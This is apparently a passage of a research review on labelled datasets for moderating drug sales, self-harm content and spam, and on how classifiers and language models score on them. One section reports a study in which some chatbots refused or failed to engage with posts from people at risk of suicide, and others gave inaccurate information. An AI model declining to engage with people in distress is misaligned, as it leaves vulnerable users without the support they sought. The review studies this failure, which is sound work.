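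Ahmad, Batyrshin and Sidorov (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multi-Class and Multi-Label Detection of Drug Use*, built a dataset about overdoses. They started with a million Reddit posts from eight forums, kept about 8,000 that seemed relevant and labelled 5,114. The labels record which of eight drugs, including alcohol, the poster took and which symptoms followed. They don't record whether a post breaks a rule. The researchers also removed adverts before labelling, so the dataset can't be used to train a model to detect drug sales.

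People labelled the first 2,000 posts, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3.5. The model then labelled the other 3,114 in two rounds, with three people correcting its mistakes after each. As with AICompanionBench, the final labels could therefore favour similar models. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini later identified the drug with 98 percent accuracy. But logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 92 percent, so the task may be fairly easy when people name the drug they took.

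A moderation team could still use these posts as examples of what to leave up. First-person accounts of an overdose contain drug names, slang and descriptions of a high, so a classifier trained only on adverts and news stories might well flag them.

### Slang with ordinary meanings

Researchers have to find posts about drugs before they can judge intent. In *This is your Twitter on drugs. Any questions?*, Buntain and Golbeck (2015) wanted to track drug trends faster than national surveys, which can take a year or more to appear. Experts gave them about 300 terms, mostly slang, for 21 drugs. These terms matched 176.7 million tweets between 30 October and 26 November 2014.

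Most of those tweets can't have been about drugs. "Weed" usually referred to cannabis, but "grass" also had its everyday meaning. One slang term for ecstasy is also a brand of sweets, and when Buntain and Golbeck checked tweets containing it by hand, they could hardly find any about drugs.

Ambiguous search words may also have kept relevant tweets out of the collection. Twitter's free service returned at most 1 percent of all tweets, however many matched. The collection averaged about 4,400 tweets a minute, which was probably close to that limit. If so, Twitter would have withheld some matching tweets, and tweets with common words that have little to do with drugs could have taken the place of tweets with rarer, more useful words.

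Even an unambiguous drug name is weak evidence of a poster's intent. In a separate random sample of tweets from April to July 2014, mentions of cocaine rose sharply in early June because many users retweeted posts about a pop singer allegedly taking it. A health agency that used the raw count to measure cocaine use would have wrongly inferred a sharp rise in use.

Buntain and Golbeck had some success with topic modelling, a method that groups words that tend to appear together. For an abbreviation that could mean either a painkiller or a video game channel, it produced one group of gaming words and two groups of drug-related words. The method separates the meanings of a term but still groups a dealer's posts with a patient's.

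Hashtags don't solve the problem either. *Analyzing and retrieving illicit drug-related posts from social media* (2016) describes drug hashtags as highly ambiguous and constantly changing, because people invent new names to avoid detection. It combines topic modelling with word embeddings to track the changes. *Choosing your platform for social media drug research* (Adams, Artigiani and Wish, 2019) also recommends embeddings for extending keyword lists, and encourages researchers to look beyond Twitter.

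*Automated Detection of Substance Use-Related Social Media Posts* (Roy, Paul and colleagues, 2017) provides a rare measurement of how misleading hashtags can be. The researchers searched Instagram for hashtags of official and street names of drugs, added other hashtags that often appeared in the results and searched again. Two people then looked at the image and text of each post. They agreed on 98,000 of 100,500 posts, and only 19,800 of those were about illicit drugs.

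Four out of five posts were irrelevant, even though the search began with drug names. Roy and colleagues report that people add drug hashtags to ordinary photographs to attract attention, and add popular hashtags, such as a singer's name, to drug posts to hide them. Repeatedly expanding the list of search terms probably added irrelevant posts too.

Their best classifier combined image and text. It had an F1 of 0.75 and an accuracy of 90 percent, but a program that called every post irrelevant would have been 80 percent accurate. The team wanted to protect teenagers from posts that make drugs look attractive, but the annotators recorded only whether a post was related to illicit drugs, so a warning about heroin could get the same label as a photograph glorifying it.

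### Hiding the drug's name

*Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEDIS, a system designed to avoid both word lists and hand-labelled training data. It judges from context whether a word refers to an illicit or misused drug, so it should flag "speed" when it means the drug but not when it describes an internet connection.

JEDIS was trained on two collections of forum posts. One has about 1.3 million posts from 46 Reddit forums, dated February 2008 to December 2017. The other has about 1.2 million posts from the forum of Silk Road, an online drug market, dated June 2011 to October 2013, when the FBI closed the market. Both include discussions of subjects other than drugs, such as security and philosophy.

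The training has four steps:

1. The researchers take 46 unambiguous drug names from a US government list and find every sentence that contains one. The drug name in each sentence becomes a positive example.
2. They choose up to five other nouns from the same sentence as negative examples, along with nouns from sentences that contain none of the 46 names. Some of these nouns are really slang for drugs, so some of the negative labels are wrong.
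3. They replace the chosen word with a blank and train BERT to decide from the rest of the sentence whether the missing word was a drug. Because BERT can't see the word, it can't simply memorise the 46 names.
4. They train a second classifier that does use the word, represented as numbers that depend on its context, and combine the two:

probability = α × (probability from the sentence with a blank) + (1 − α) × (probability from the word)

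The researchers kept α between 0.9 and 0.99, so the sentence with the blank gets at least 90 percent of the weight. If α is 0.9, a probability of 0.8 for the sentence and 0.2 for the word gives a result of 0.74. The word still helps in sentences such as "Oh boy do I love ___", where the blank could be ketamine or Fridays.

For the test, two specialists from a cybersecurity company labelled 1,000 sentences from each collection (kappa 0.86 and 0.87). Song and colleagues left out sentences containing any of the 46 names, so the system had to recognise drug words it had not been given. About one noun in ten was a drug word.

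They compared JEDIS with eight other methods, five of which appear in the table below. Three of these make a fixed list of suspicious words. Word2Vec looks for words used in similar contexts to known drug names, CantReader looks for words that drug forums use differently from ordinary websites, and a method by Zhu and colleagues uses a language model to predict which words could replace a known drug name. The fill-in-the-blank method hides the word being tested and flags it if a known drug name is among the model's top predictions. They prompted GPT-4o mini with the definition and the annotators' guidelines.

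| Method | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 | Silk Road precision | Silk Road recall | Silk Road F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec list | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| CantReader list | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Zhu list | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Fill-in-the-blank, trained on the same forum | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
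| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| JEDIS | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The word lists missed most of the drug words, although their recall would probably be higher on ordinary posts, where many people use a drug's usual name. Context clearly helps, but the evidence for JEDIS's particular design is weaker, since the simpler fill-in-the-blank method came within three points of it on Silk Road. GPT-4o mini caught more than either, but over half of its flags were wrong. It is also a small model from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

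JEDIS still depends on its starting list. Recall on Reddit fell from 0.62 to 0.34 when JEDIS started with only 23 of the 46 names. Adding words that the system had found raised F1 by only about one point. A team could use it to extend a short list, but someone would have to check the new words.

Legal drugs caused many of the false alarms, because people write about alcohol and caffeine in much the same way as they do about illicit drugs. Prescription medicines are even harder to classify. If somebody asks whether a stimulant will affect their workouts, the sentence may not show whether a doctor prescribed it. Song and colleagues suggest that platforms treat such cases as a matter of policy.

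JEDIS also isn't designed to determine intent. "Two years off heroin" and "heroin for sale" both contain a word that refers to an illicit drug, so even a perfect version would flag both. A moderator could use it to find posts about drugs, but would need another classifier, or a person, to decide which ones break the rules.

### What an old corpus misses

The table lists the collections by age. Where the collection dates aren't known, it gives the year of publication.

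| Collection | Source | Dates | Labelled material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Silk Road forum | 2011–2013 | 1,000 sentences |
| Song and colleagues | Reddit | 2008–2017 | 1,000 sentences |
| Buntain and Golbeck | Twitter | 2014 | None |
| Roy and colleagues | Instagram | Published 2017 | 98,000 posts |
| Ma and colleagues | Twitter | 2020–2021 | 28,839 users |
| Ahmad and colleagues, opioid roles | Reddit | 2023–2024 | 5,764 posts |
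| Ahmad and colleagues, overdoses | Reddit | Published 2025 | 5,114 posts |

The most obvious change is in the substances themselves. In *Mephedrone annotations for Twitter*, Kolliakou, Ball and colleagues (2015) published 5,000 tweets labelled for relevance to mephedrone, which they described as a novel psychoactive substance. A dataset like this can be very useful while a drug is new, but it contains no examples for the drug's replacements. Ahmad and colleagues describe a shift in the US from prescription opioids to illicit fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. A forum that closed in 2013 has no posts from the later years of that shift.

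JEDIS should handle new names better than a word list does, as long as people use them in familiar sentences. But its training data omits emoji and other characters outside the basic English set, as well as sentences of fewer than six words, so an advert made up of a few emoji and a contact link would be very unlike anything it learned from.

Sales channels can disappear. *Detecting Illicit Drug Ads in Google+ Using Machine Learning* reports high accuracy on millions of posts from Google+, a social network that Google closed to the public in 2019. Silk Road's forum had long discussions among people who had already found a drug market, while a dealer on a general social network has to attract strangers and move them into private messages. Ahmad and colleagues note that sales usually happen in private conversations, which a collection of public posts can't include.

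None of these collections comes from Telegram or TikTok. The Instagram data is almost a decade old. Its labels describe the image and text together, so the text of some posts may not show that they are drug-related. This problem would probably be worse on a video platform, where the drug might appear only on screen or in speech.

It is harder to say how much accuracy a classifier loses as its data ages. When Song and colleagues trained JEDIS on Silk Road and tested it on Reddit, F1 was 0.59, compared with 0.64 after training on Reddit. When they trained it on Reddit and tested it on Silk Road, F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.63 after training on Silk Road. The losses are modest, but the Silk Road posts date from the same years as part of the Reddit collection, so the test measures the effect of changing forums more than the effect of time.

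Ma and colleagues ran a live test on Twitter in January 2025, more than three years after their main collection ended. The system's macro-F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 on the older data. But they gave the system ten newly labelled users to learn from, and found the test accounts by starting from sellers they already knew. With only 61 participants among 416 users, the drop could also be partly due to chance.

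SABIA's data would allow a more direct test, at least over a short period. Ahmad and colleagues could have trained a classifier on the 2023 posts and tested it on the 2024 posts, both labelled by the same annotators under the same guidelines. They instead split the posts without regard to date, so their classifier could learn a new slang term from posts written in the same months as the test posts.

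## Self-harm: people at risk and posts that cause harm

A post about suicide can be a sign that its author is in danger, and it can also endanger its readers. Most suicide datasets record only the risk to the author, but moderators also need to know whether a post encourages suicide, glorifies it or gives instructions.

Platforms need to respond differently to the two kinds of risk. If someone writes that they can't face another week, a platform might show them a helpline number, and deleting the post could cut them off from people who would have replied. If someone urges others to kill themselves, the platform should take the post down. A classifier trained only to detect risk to the author could easily miss the second post, because its author shows no distress.

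### A Korean benchmark for harm to readers

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, built a small Korean dataset to measure harm to readers. It has 452 posts, most of them from Twitter, in five categories. Each category has its own moderation response. (The published category counts add up to 450.)

| Category | Posts | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 65 | Encourages or assists suicide | Report to the police and the platform |
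| Harmful | 66 | Legal, but clearly likely to lead to suicide or self-harm | Report to the platform |
| Potentially harmful | 163 | May trigger some readers but not others, or may even help them | Report to the platform if severe |
| Harmless | 59 | Prevention or neutral information | None |
| Unrelated | 97 | Not about suicide | None |

The largest category has no fixed response. It covers material such as vivid personal accounts and memorial pages, which can comfort some readers and distress others.

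Two medical specialists labelled each post independently, with a kappa of 0.77, and a third helped to settle disagreements. Park and colleagues kept the dataset small because harmful posts are rare, medical specialists are expensive and the work is distressing. As a result, the test set has only about 55 posts in each of the two most serious categories.

GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.66 for illegal content and 0.77 for harmful content. It read an English machine translation, so these scores may not apply to the original Korean. They could also be too high, because the team used an OpenAI model to choose which of the 43,244 collected posts the specialists would label. Harmful posts that such models tend to overlook are probably underrepresented.

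Some posts suggest that the writer needs help and also put readers at risk. In one published example, the writer lists ways they might die. The specialists labelled the post illegal because it names methods, so a moderator would report it to the police and the platform. Park and colleagues' moderation policy has no step for offering the writer support, which suggests that a platform would need two labels for such a post, one for the risk to the writer and one for the risk to readers.

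### Four Reddit datasets about people at risk

The best-known English datasets draw mainly on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts seek peer support. The University of Maryland dataset gives each user one of four risk levels. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) adapts the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a questionnaire clinicians use to assess suicide risk. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025) uses a similar adaptation for a larger dataset. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, April 2026) combines four mental health datasets, one of which covers suicide.

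| Dataset | Size | Labellers | Agreement | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (version used in 2022) | 1,105 posts, 496 users | Experts and crowd workers | Not given for this version | From the university |
| Columbia scale | 7,327 posts, 448 users | Four psychiatrists | 0.76 for posts, 0.69 for users (Krippendorff's alpha) | Not openly available |
| RSD-15K | 14,613 posts, 1,265 users | Three people with knowledge of psychology | Kappa 0.72, on 30% of posts | On application |
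| 2026 Reddit suite, suicide part | 37,821 posts | Two people, for 756 posts | Kappa 0.85 and 0.90 | Public |
| Korean benchmark | 452 posts | Two medical specialists, with a third for disagreements | Kappa 0.77 | After an ethics check |

In the version of the Maryland data that Long and colleagues used, 58 percent of posts came from users at severe risk. Three common types of neural network classified 45 to 60 percent of posts correctly, so most did no better than a program that labels every post "severe". The language model RoBERTa did best. The low scores may partly reflect the labels, since each post is given its author's risk level regardless of what the post says. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) still uses the Maryland data but joins each user's posts into one text, which better suits labels that describe users.

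Gaur and colleagues added a category for "supportive" users, who share their own experiences to help others and make up about 27 percent of the users. Moderators would usually want to leave supportive users' posts up, but these can look much like posts by people at risk because both describe suicidal thoughts. One of the team's classifiers, which processed all of a user's posts together, mislabelled 20 percent of users with suicidal behaviour as supportive. Another, which processed the posts in order, mislabelled 42 percent.

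The psychiatrists originally labelled 500 users. Gaur and colleagues removed 52 who had mentioned risk factors, such as a death in the family, without saying they wanted to harm themselves. The psychiatrists had often disagreed about these users' posts. Removing them probably made agreement look better, but it also took out borderline cases that moderators will meet in practice.

In RSD-15K, all three labellers read the same 4,384 posts, and only one person read each of the other 10,229. Supervisors checked a tenth of each day's labels and accepted them if more than 85 percent were correct. The labels are "attempt", "behaviour", "ideation" (thoughts of suicide without action) and "indicator". Despite its name, "indicator" is for posts that show no suicidal risk, such as those by people worried about a friend.

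None of these four datasets has a label for posts that encourage suicide or give instructions for it. Under RSD-15K's rules, a post urging somebody else to die would be labeled "indicator" if its author showed no sign of being suicidal. A post by a worried friend would get the same label.

Some older Twitter datasets come closer to what moderators need. *Suicidal Ideation Detection on Social Media* (Abdulsalam and Alhothali, 2022) describes one labelling scheme that separates suicidal intent from campaigning, support, news reports and flippant remarks. It would help moderators avoid removing harmless posts, but it has no separate class for posts that encourage self-harm.

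Flippant remarks matter because they are common in keyword samples. All 660 labelled tweets in Long and colleagues' dataset contained a suicide-related phrase, but the labellers marked 293 (44 percent) as safe to ignore and only 103 as strongly concerning.

### Self-injury, eating disorders and other languages

People who injure themselves don't always intend to die, but the main labels in these five datasets don't separate non-suicidal self-injury from suicidal behaviour. RSD-15K puts non-suicidal self-injury under "behaviour", along with preparations for suicide. The Korean definition of harmful content covers both suicide and self-harm. This may not matter much when a platform has the same rule for both, but it does matter if the platform wants to offer different kinds of support for each.

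None of the five has eating disorders among its main labels either. The CLEF tasks on anorexia concern people at risk, not harmful posts. Puspo and colleagues list no eating disorder dataset in their review of sources beyond social media, but they searched for terms such as depression, anxiety and suicide, so they could have missed some. A classifier trained only on suicide data would be unlikely to learn to recognize posts that glorify anorexia.

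Four of the five datasets are in English. Abdulsalam and Alhothali reviewed 24 studies from 2014 to 2020, of which seven used other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Russian and Filipino. Some teams found posts by translating English search terms, which could miss expressions with no English equivalent.

Sixty-two percent of the datasets that Puspo and colleagues found outside social media are in English. Eleven cover suicide, including collections of clinical interviews in Korean and Chinese. Patient interviews are very different from public posts, so these collections may be of limited use for training a moderation classifier.

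### Labels taken from forums

The largest dataset in this section uses the forum where each post appeared as a proxy for labels from human readers. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, used 231,998 Reddit posts, split almost equally between r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers, a general forum for young people. The dataset labels every r/SuicideWatch post as suicidal and every r/teenagers post as non-suicidal.

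The method takes little effort and isn't new. Abdulsalam and Alhothali describe an earlier dataset that gave 3,549 r/SuicideWatch posts one label and the same number of popular Reddit posts the other.

Labeling posts by subreddit will get some of them wrong. Someone who asks r/SuicideWatch how to help a suicidal sister is labeled suicidal, and a teenager who tells r/teenagers that they want to die is labeled non-suicidal. For RSD-15K, human annotators read 14,613 posts from r/SuicideWatch and labeled 4,615 of them (32 percent) "no risk", which gives a rough idea of how common the first error is.

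That figure may be too high for the forum as a whole. The users in RSD-15K averaged 11.6 posts each, compared with 1.8 in the collection from which Zheng and colleagues chose them, and frequent posters may spend more of their time supporting others.

In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found fewer errors in first posts. Two psychologists reviewed the histories of 150 people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch. Of these people, 84 percent explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a personal crisis in their first post there. Some of the other 16 percent may still have been at risk.

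These errors would not show in a classifier's score on the forum labels. A classifier that perfectly separates r/SuicideWatch from r/teenagers has an F1 of 1.00 on those labels. If human readers would find no risk in 32 percent of the r/SuicideWatch posts, its precision against their judgments is 0.68 and its F1 is 0.81. If that share is 16 percent, its F1 is 0.91. Both calculations assume that no r/teenagers post is suicidal, so the true F1 could be lower.

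### Can forum differences explain the high scores?

A classifier can do well on the forum labels without recognising suicidal thoughts, because the two forums differ in many other ways. Posts about homework, games or dating are probably common in r/teenagers and rare in r/SuicideWatch. A classifier that learned to recognise these subjects would get most of the labels right, but it might flag an unhappy post about a divorce because the post doesn't sound like r/teenagers.

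Hasan and Saquer report F1 scores of roughly 93 to 99 percent across their suite and treat them as evidence that the data is reliable. If classifiers were relying on differences between forums, scores should fall when the forums are more alike. The results mostly fit that pattern:

| What the classifier had to separate | Highest reported F1 |
|---|---|
| Mental health forums from forums on politics, sport, cycling and confidence | 0.995 |
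| r/SuicideWatch from r/teenagers | 0.98 |
| r/SuicideWatch from a mixture that includes other mental health forums | 0.93 |
| Four risk levels within r/SuicideWatch, labelled by people | 0.70 or 0.77 |

The last row gives macro-F1, for which Zheng and colleagues report different values in two tables. The drop from 0.93 can't be entirely due to the loss of forum clues, because choosing between four labels is harder than choosing between two. The rows also come from different teams and models.

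In the data behind the first row, links appeared in 26 percent of posts from the control forums but only 3 percent of posts from the mental health forums. The mental health posts also had about three times as many pronouns. A program could make many correct guesses from these two features without detecting any symptoms.

Hasan and Saquer tested the classifier for this task on five forums it hadn't seen in training, and F1 fell from 0.995 to 0.96. That is still very high, but the new test had a similar weakness. It compared forums on subjects such as social anxiety with forums on travel and geopolitics, so a classifier that had learned to separate personal troubles from general discussion would have done well.

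A classifier for bipolar disorder is an exception to this pattern. It had an F1 of about 0.98, even though some of the non-bipolar posts came from forums on depression and social anxiety. But Hasan and Saquer had selected bipolar posts in which users said they had the disorder, so the classifier may often have needed only to detect the word "bipolar".

The better evidence for the suicide labels comes from a sample of 756 posts that two people read. Hasan and Saquer report two kappas, which suggests that they compared each reader's labels with the existing ones. If so, the existing labels were mostly right, at least under the team's own rules. Those rules define suicidal posts by overt intention, past attempts or concrete plans, and non-suicidal posts as public matters or casual conversation. They don't cover posts by worried friends. Hasan and Saquer don't explain how they labelled the other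 37,065 posts.

In a zero-shot test on the r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers data, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.85 when prompted to act as a balanced expert. BERT, a much smaller model that Song and colleagues had fine-tuned on that data, had an F1 of 0.97. BERT may have learned the task better. But GPT-5 had no training on the forum labels, so some of its apparent mistakes could be r/SuicideWatch posts that show no risk or r/teenagers posts that do. Someone would have to read the posts on which the two models disagree to find out.

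These results suggest that forum differences account for part of the high scores, but they do not show how much. Subject matter can also cause classification errors within a single forum. Ghanadian and colleagues warn that classifiers may learn to treat common subjects in suicidal posts, such as depression or relationship problems, as sufficient evidence of suicidal thoughts. They may then miss people whose distress concerns something rarer in the data, such as immigration or racism.

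### Explicit and implicit suicidal thoughts

Explicit suicidal ideation is a direct statement of wanting to die. Implicit ideation is a hint, such as a remark that everyone would be better off without the writer. It is harder to detect and easy to confuse with ordinary sadness or a dark joke.

Song and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on the forum data could recognise suicidal thoughts expressed indirectly. They used DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,605 such posts written by language models. BERT identified 97 percent of the suicidal posts from Reddit and 88 percent of the synthetic ones.

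Truncation may explain the drop. The synthetic posts averaged 420 tokens, but Song and colleagues limited BERT's input to 256. This probably cut off the end of many posts, where the hint might have been.

A more serious problem is that the synthetic test contains no non-suicidal posts. A classifier can't raise a false alarm on it, so precision is always 1 and F1 depends only on recall:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

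For BERT, that gives 2 × 0.885 / 1.885, or 0.94. Song and colleagues' system, which sends uncertain posts from BERT to a second stage, scored 0.997. But a program that flagged every text would score 1.00, so this result can't show that the system distinguishes a hint of suicide from an ordinary complaint.

GPT-5's results show how misleading such scores can be. When Song and colleagues prompted it to be extremely sensitive to possible signs of suicide, its F1 was 0.995 on the synthetic posts but only 0.71 on Reddit, where about 45 percent of its flags were wrong according to the forum labels. With a balanced prompt, it caught 52 percent of the synthetic posts. A better test would mix posts that hint at suicide with sad but non-suicidal ones, preferably written by people.

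Shimgekar and colleagues tried to detect risk before people had posted on r/SuicideWatch. They compared 500 people who later posted there with 500 who had never posted in a mental health forum, and gave the model earlier posts, replies and posts by other users in the same network. Their best model had an F1 of 0.946. Psychologists judged that 87 percent of the histories they reviewed contained no explicit suicidal content before the first r/SuicideWatch post.

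This proxy label is even less direct, since a post about a film counts as positive if its author later posted on r/SuicideWatch. The comparison group also makes the task easier, because nobody in it had ever used a mental health forum, while people who post on r/SuicideWatch may already have written about depression elsewhere. The model could therefore have learned to recognise people who discuss their mental health, most of whom may not be suicidal.

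A high score on any of these datasets is weak evidence that a model will perform well in a new setting. OpenAI's poor results with public self-harm data also suggest this, though OpenAI may have used different datasets.

### How language models reply to suicidal posts

Researchers now also use suicide datasets to test chatbots. In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues asked eight language models, most of them fairly small, to reply to 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 from a self-harm dataset called SH-Detection and the 243 posts labelled as self-harm in X-Sensitive.

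The researchers varied whether the prompt identified the kind of distress or self-harm expressed in the post and whether it included instructions that clinicians had helped to write. These instructions covered how to acknowledge distress, when to ask about immediate safety and when to direct someone to a crisis line. Another language model then judged whether each reply engaged with the person and checked it for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring distress or giving inaccurate information.

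Without extra help, Phi-4-mini refused or failed to engage with 21 to 28 percent of posts, depending on the dataset. Most of the other models rarely did so, but many of their replies had problems. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, the share of replies with at least one problem ranged from 18 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 64 percent for MedGemma, a medical model.

Giving the models labels for what a post expressed sometimes made their replies worse. With the labels, Llama 3.1 8B failed to engage with 1 percent of r/SuicideWatch posts, down from 13 percent, but its share of problematic replies rose from 56 to 72 percent. Gemma 3 27B gave inaccurate information in 63 percent of its replies to X-Sensitive posts, up from 14 percent without the labels. Suppressing the internal signals linked to refusal made two models refuse less but did not reliably make their replies safer.

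The clinicians' instructions helped much more. On r/SuicideWatch posts, they reduced the share of problematic replies to between 2 and 5 percent for every model, even without labels. Across all models and datasets, the reduction was statistically significant in 22 of 24 comparisons, and both exceptions were on X-Sensitive.

Some of this improvement may come from the design of the test, because the instructions tell models to do several things the judge rewards, such as acknowledging distress. Goel and colleagues note that their measures can't show whether a person in crisis would find a reply supportive. The instructions also give US emergency numbers, which would be little help to someone posting from another country.

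Goel and colleagues treat all the posts as disclosures by people who may need support, and they used labels to assign the r/SuicideWatch posts to the crisis level. But people also use that forum to ask how to help someone else, and a crisis reply to a worried sister would address the wrong person. The self-harm label in X-Sensitive also applies to posts that promote self-harm, whether or not the author is in distress. For some of those 243 posts, a sympathetic reply might be what the author needs, but for others, protecting readers would be more urgent.

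## Spam: plentiful data that is old or from another medium

Researchers have published far more labelled data on spam than on drugs or self-harm, but the standard datasets contain email and text messages, and most are at least fifteen years old. Social network moderators deal with fake giveaways, copied replies and accounts that follow strangers to get attention, none of which appear in an email dataset from 2006. Whether a message is spam also depends on how many people receive it and whether they wanted it, which the text may not show.

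### The standard datasets

The table shows three of the most widely used spam datasets. The figures for Ling-Spam come from *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025), and those for the other two come from *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Date | Legitimate messages | Spam messages | Main source of the legitimate messages |
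|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | Before 2010 | 2,359 | 468 | A mailing list for linguists |
| Enron-Spam | 2006 | 16,545 | 17,170 | Staff of the energy company Enron |
| SMS Spam Collection | 2011 | 4,827 | 747 | A university collection from Singapore |

In each dataset, the legitimate messages come from a narrow group of people, so a classifier can do well by learning how that group writes. In the SMS Spam Collection, 70 percent of the legitimate texts come from the National University of Singapore, while more than half of the spam comes from a British collection. Signs of Singaporean English are therefore a clue that a text is legitimate. Length is another clue, since the spam averages 139 characters and the legitimate texts 71. A 2024 model reached 99.84 percent accuracy on this dataset, which leaves almost no room to show that a newer method is better.

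All three datasets are still in use. Tang and Li trained and tested on them in 2025, and Pritom and colleagues found that the 2011 collection is the most used public dataset in studies of text-message phishing. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, examined 100 papers on detecting phishing email and found that the vast majority used the same eight datasets, seven of which contain mostly email from before 2010. One message in SpamAssassin, one of the eight, offers a chance to win a Pentium PC. Das, Baki and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective*, had already found that almost 70 percent of papers on phishing email used old datasets.

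Combining old and new data can also let a classifier separate spam from legitimate email by age. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) uses 2,500 legitimate emails from Enron and 2,500 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024. The Enron emails became public by 2004, so every phishing email is at least a decade newer than the legitimate ones. A classifier could learn that any mention of a recent product or service means phishing.

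The number of datasets also overstates how much independent data there is. A 2022 dataset of text-message phishing shares 4,753 of its 5,971 messages with the 2011 collection, so a good score on both is little more evidence than a good score on one. Raw sizes can also exaggerate the amount of usable data. *PEEK* (2024) cleaned a set of 41,446 phishing emails from Cambridge and was left with only 7,071.

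Privacy helps to explain why researchers keep using Enron's email, which became public through an investigation into the company. Few organisations would let strangers read their staff's messages. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) gives this as a reason for writing synthetic email for an invented company.

### Spam, phishing, scams and unwanted promotion

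Many spam datasets mix messages that a moderator may want to treat differently. Unwanted promotion advertises something, often a real product, to people who never asked to hear about it. A scam deceives people to get something from them, usually money. In phishing, the sender poses as a bank, an employer or someone else the victim trusts to get passwords or card details.

These categories overlap. *Application of AI-based Models for Online Fraud Detection and Analysis* (Papasavva, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 223 studies and found no universally accepted definition of online fraud. A fake tax demand can be both a tax scam and phishing, and an investment scam may include a phishing website.

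Spam can overlap with all of these because it depends on how a message reaches people. A shop that emails a genuine discount to 50,000 strangers is spamming them but not deceiving them. Someone who spends months winning one person's trust on a dating site before asking for money is running a scam, but hasn't sent spam in the usual sense.

Dataset creators differ in how they separate spam from phishing. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) count every unsolicited text as spam, including phishing. Pajola and colleagues complain that older email datasets often label ordinary spam as phishing. A platform that used such labels to decide which accounts to report for fraud could report people who had only sent annoying adverts.

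*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2026) presents a dataset with separate labels for phishing, spam and legitimate email. The dataset contains 3,300 real emails and six rewritten versions of each. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the subject and body, its F1 was 0.94 for phishing but 0.43 for spam. It identified 29 percent of the spam and classified most of the rest as legitimate. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, identified 25 percent.

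Toth and colleagues attribute these errors to the difficulty of telling spam from wanted email. An invitation to a conference may be useful to one researcher and junk to another, so the models would need information about the recipient. Some of the labels may also be wrong. One email labelled as phishing turned out to be a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

### Repetition and consent

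Suppose 100 people receive the same email about a sale, and 60 of them never signed up for it. The email is spam for those 60 but not for the other 40. A classifier that sees only the text must give all 100 copies the same label, so it will get at least 40 wrong, even with more training data of the same kind.

Whether a message is spam can also depend on repetition. "I've just opened a bakery on Mill Road, come and say hello" is a friendly message to a neighbour, but most platforms would treat it as spam if one account sent it to a thousand strangers in an hour. A dataset that contains the message once, without the sender or the number of copies, lacks the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. Removing duplicates is a sensible way to prevent the same text from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it also removes any record of repetition.

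Filters in use often have this evidence. Salman and colleagues describe how mobile networks check where a text came from, how many messages the sender sends and how similar those messages are. Some phone apps also check the sender's reputation and look up links. Meta similarly limits how quickly an account can post, and Bluesky, a smaller social network, applies some spam labels to whole accounts.

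A few datasets preserve part of this information. Pritom and colleagues describe one with 68,029 phishing texts from 11 public gateways, websites that display messages sent to shared phone numbers. A companion file groups messages with the same wording into campaigns, even if the sender or link changed, and records when and how often each campaign appeared. But all the messages are phishing. Banks send thousands of nearly identical texts with login codes, so a classifier needs examples of legitimate bulk messages to learn that repetition alone doesn't make a message spam.

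It isn't clear how much extra information of this kind would help. When Toth and colleagues added senders, links and attachment names, Gemini's recall on spam fell from 29 to 25 percent. However, a language model had invented many of the links and attachment names, and its instructions allowed real company domains in spam. This may have made the spam look more legitimate, so the result is weak evidence of how genuine sender data would affect recall. The added details also didn't include how many copies a sender had sent or whether the recipient had signed up.

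### Spam on social media

The best-known social media dataset with a spam label probably comes from Founta and colleagues' *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018). It contains about 80,000 tweets, which crowd workers labelled as abusive, hateful, normal or spam. Wiegand and colleagues used it as one of six datasets to study sampling, but they were interested only in abuse.

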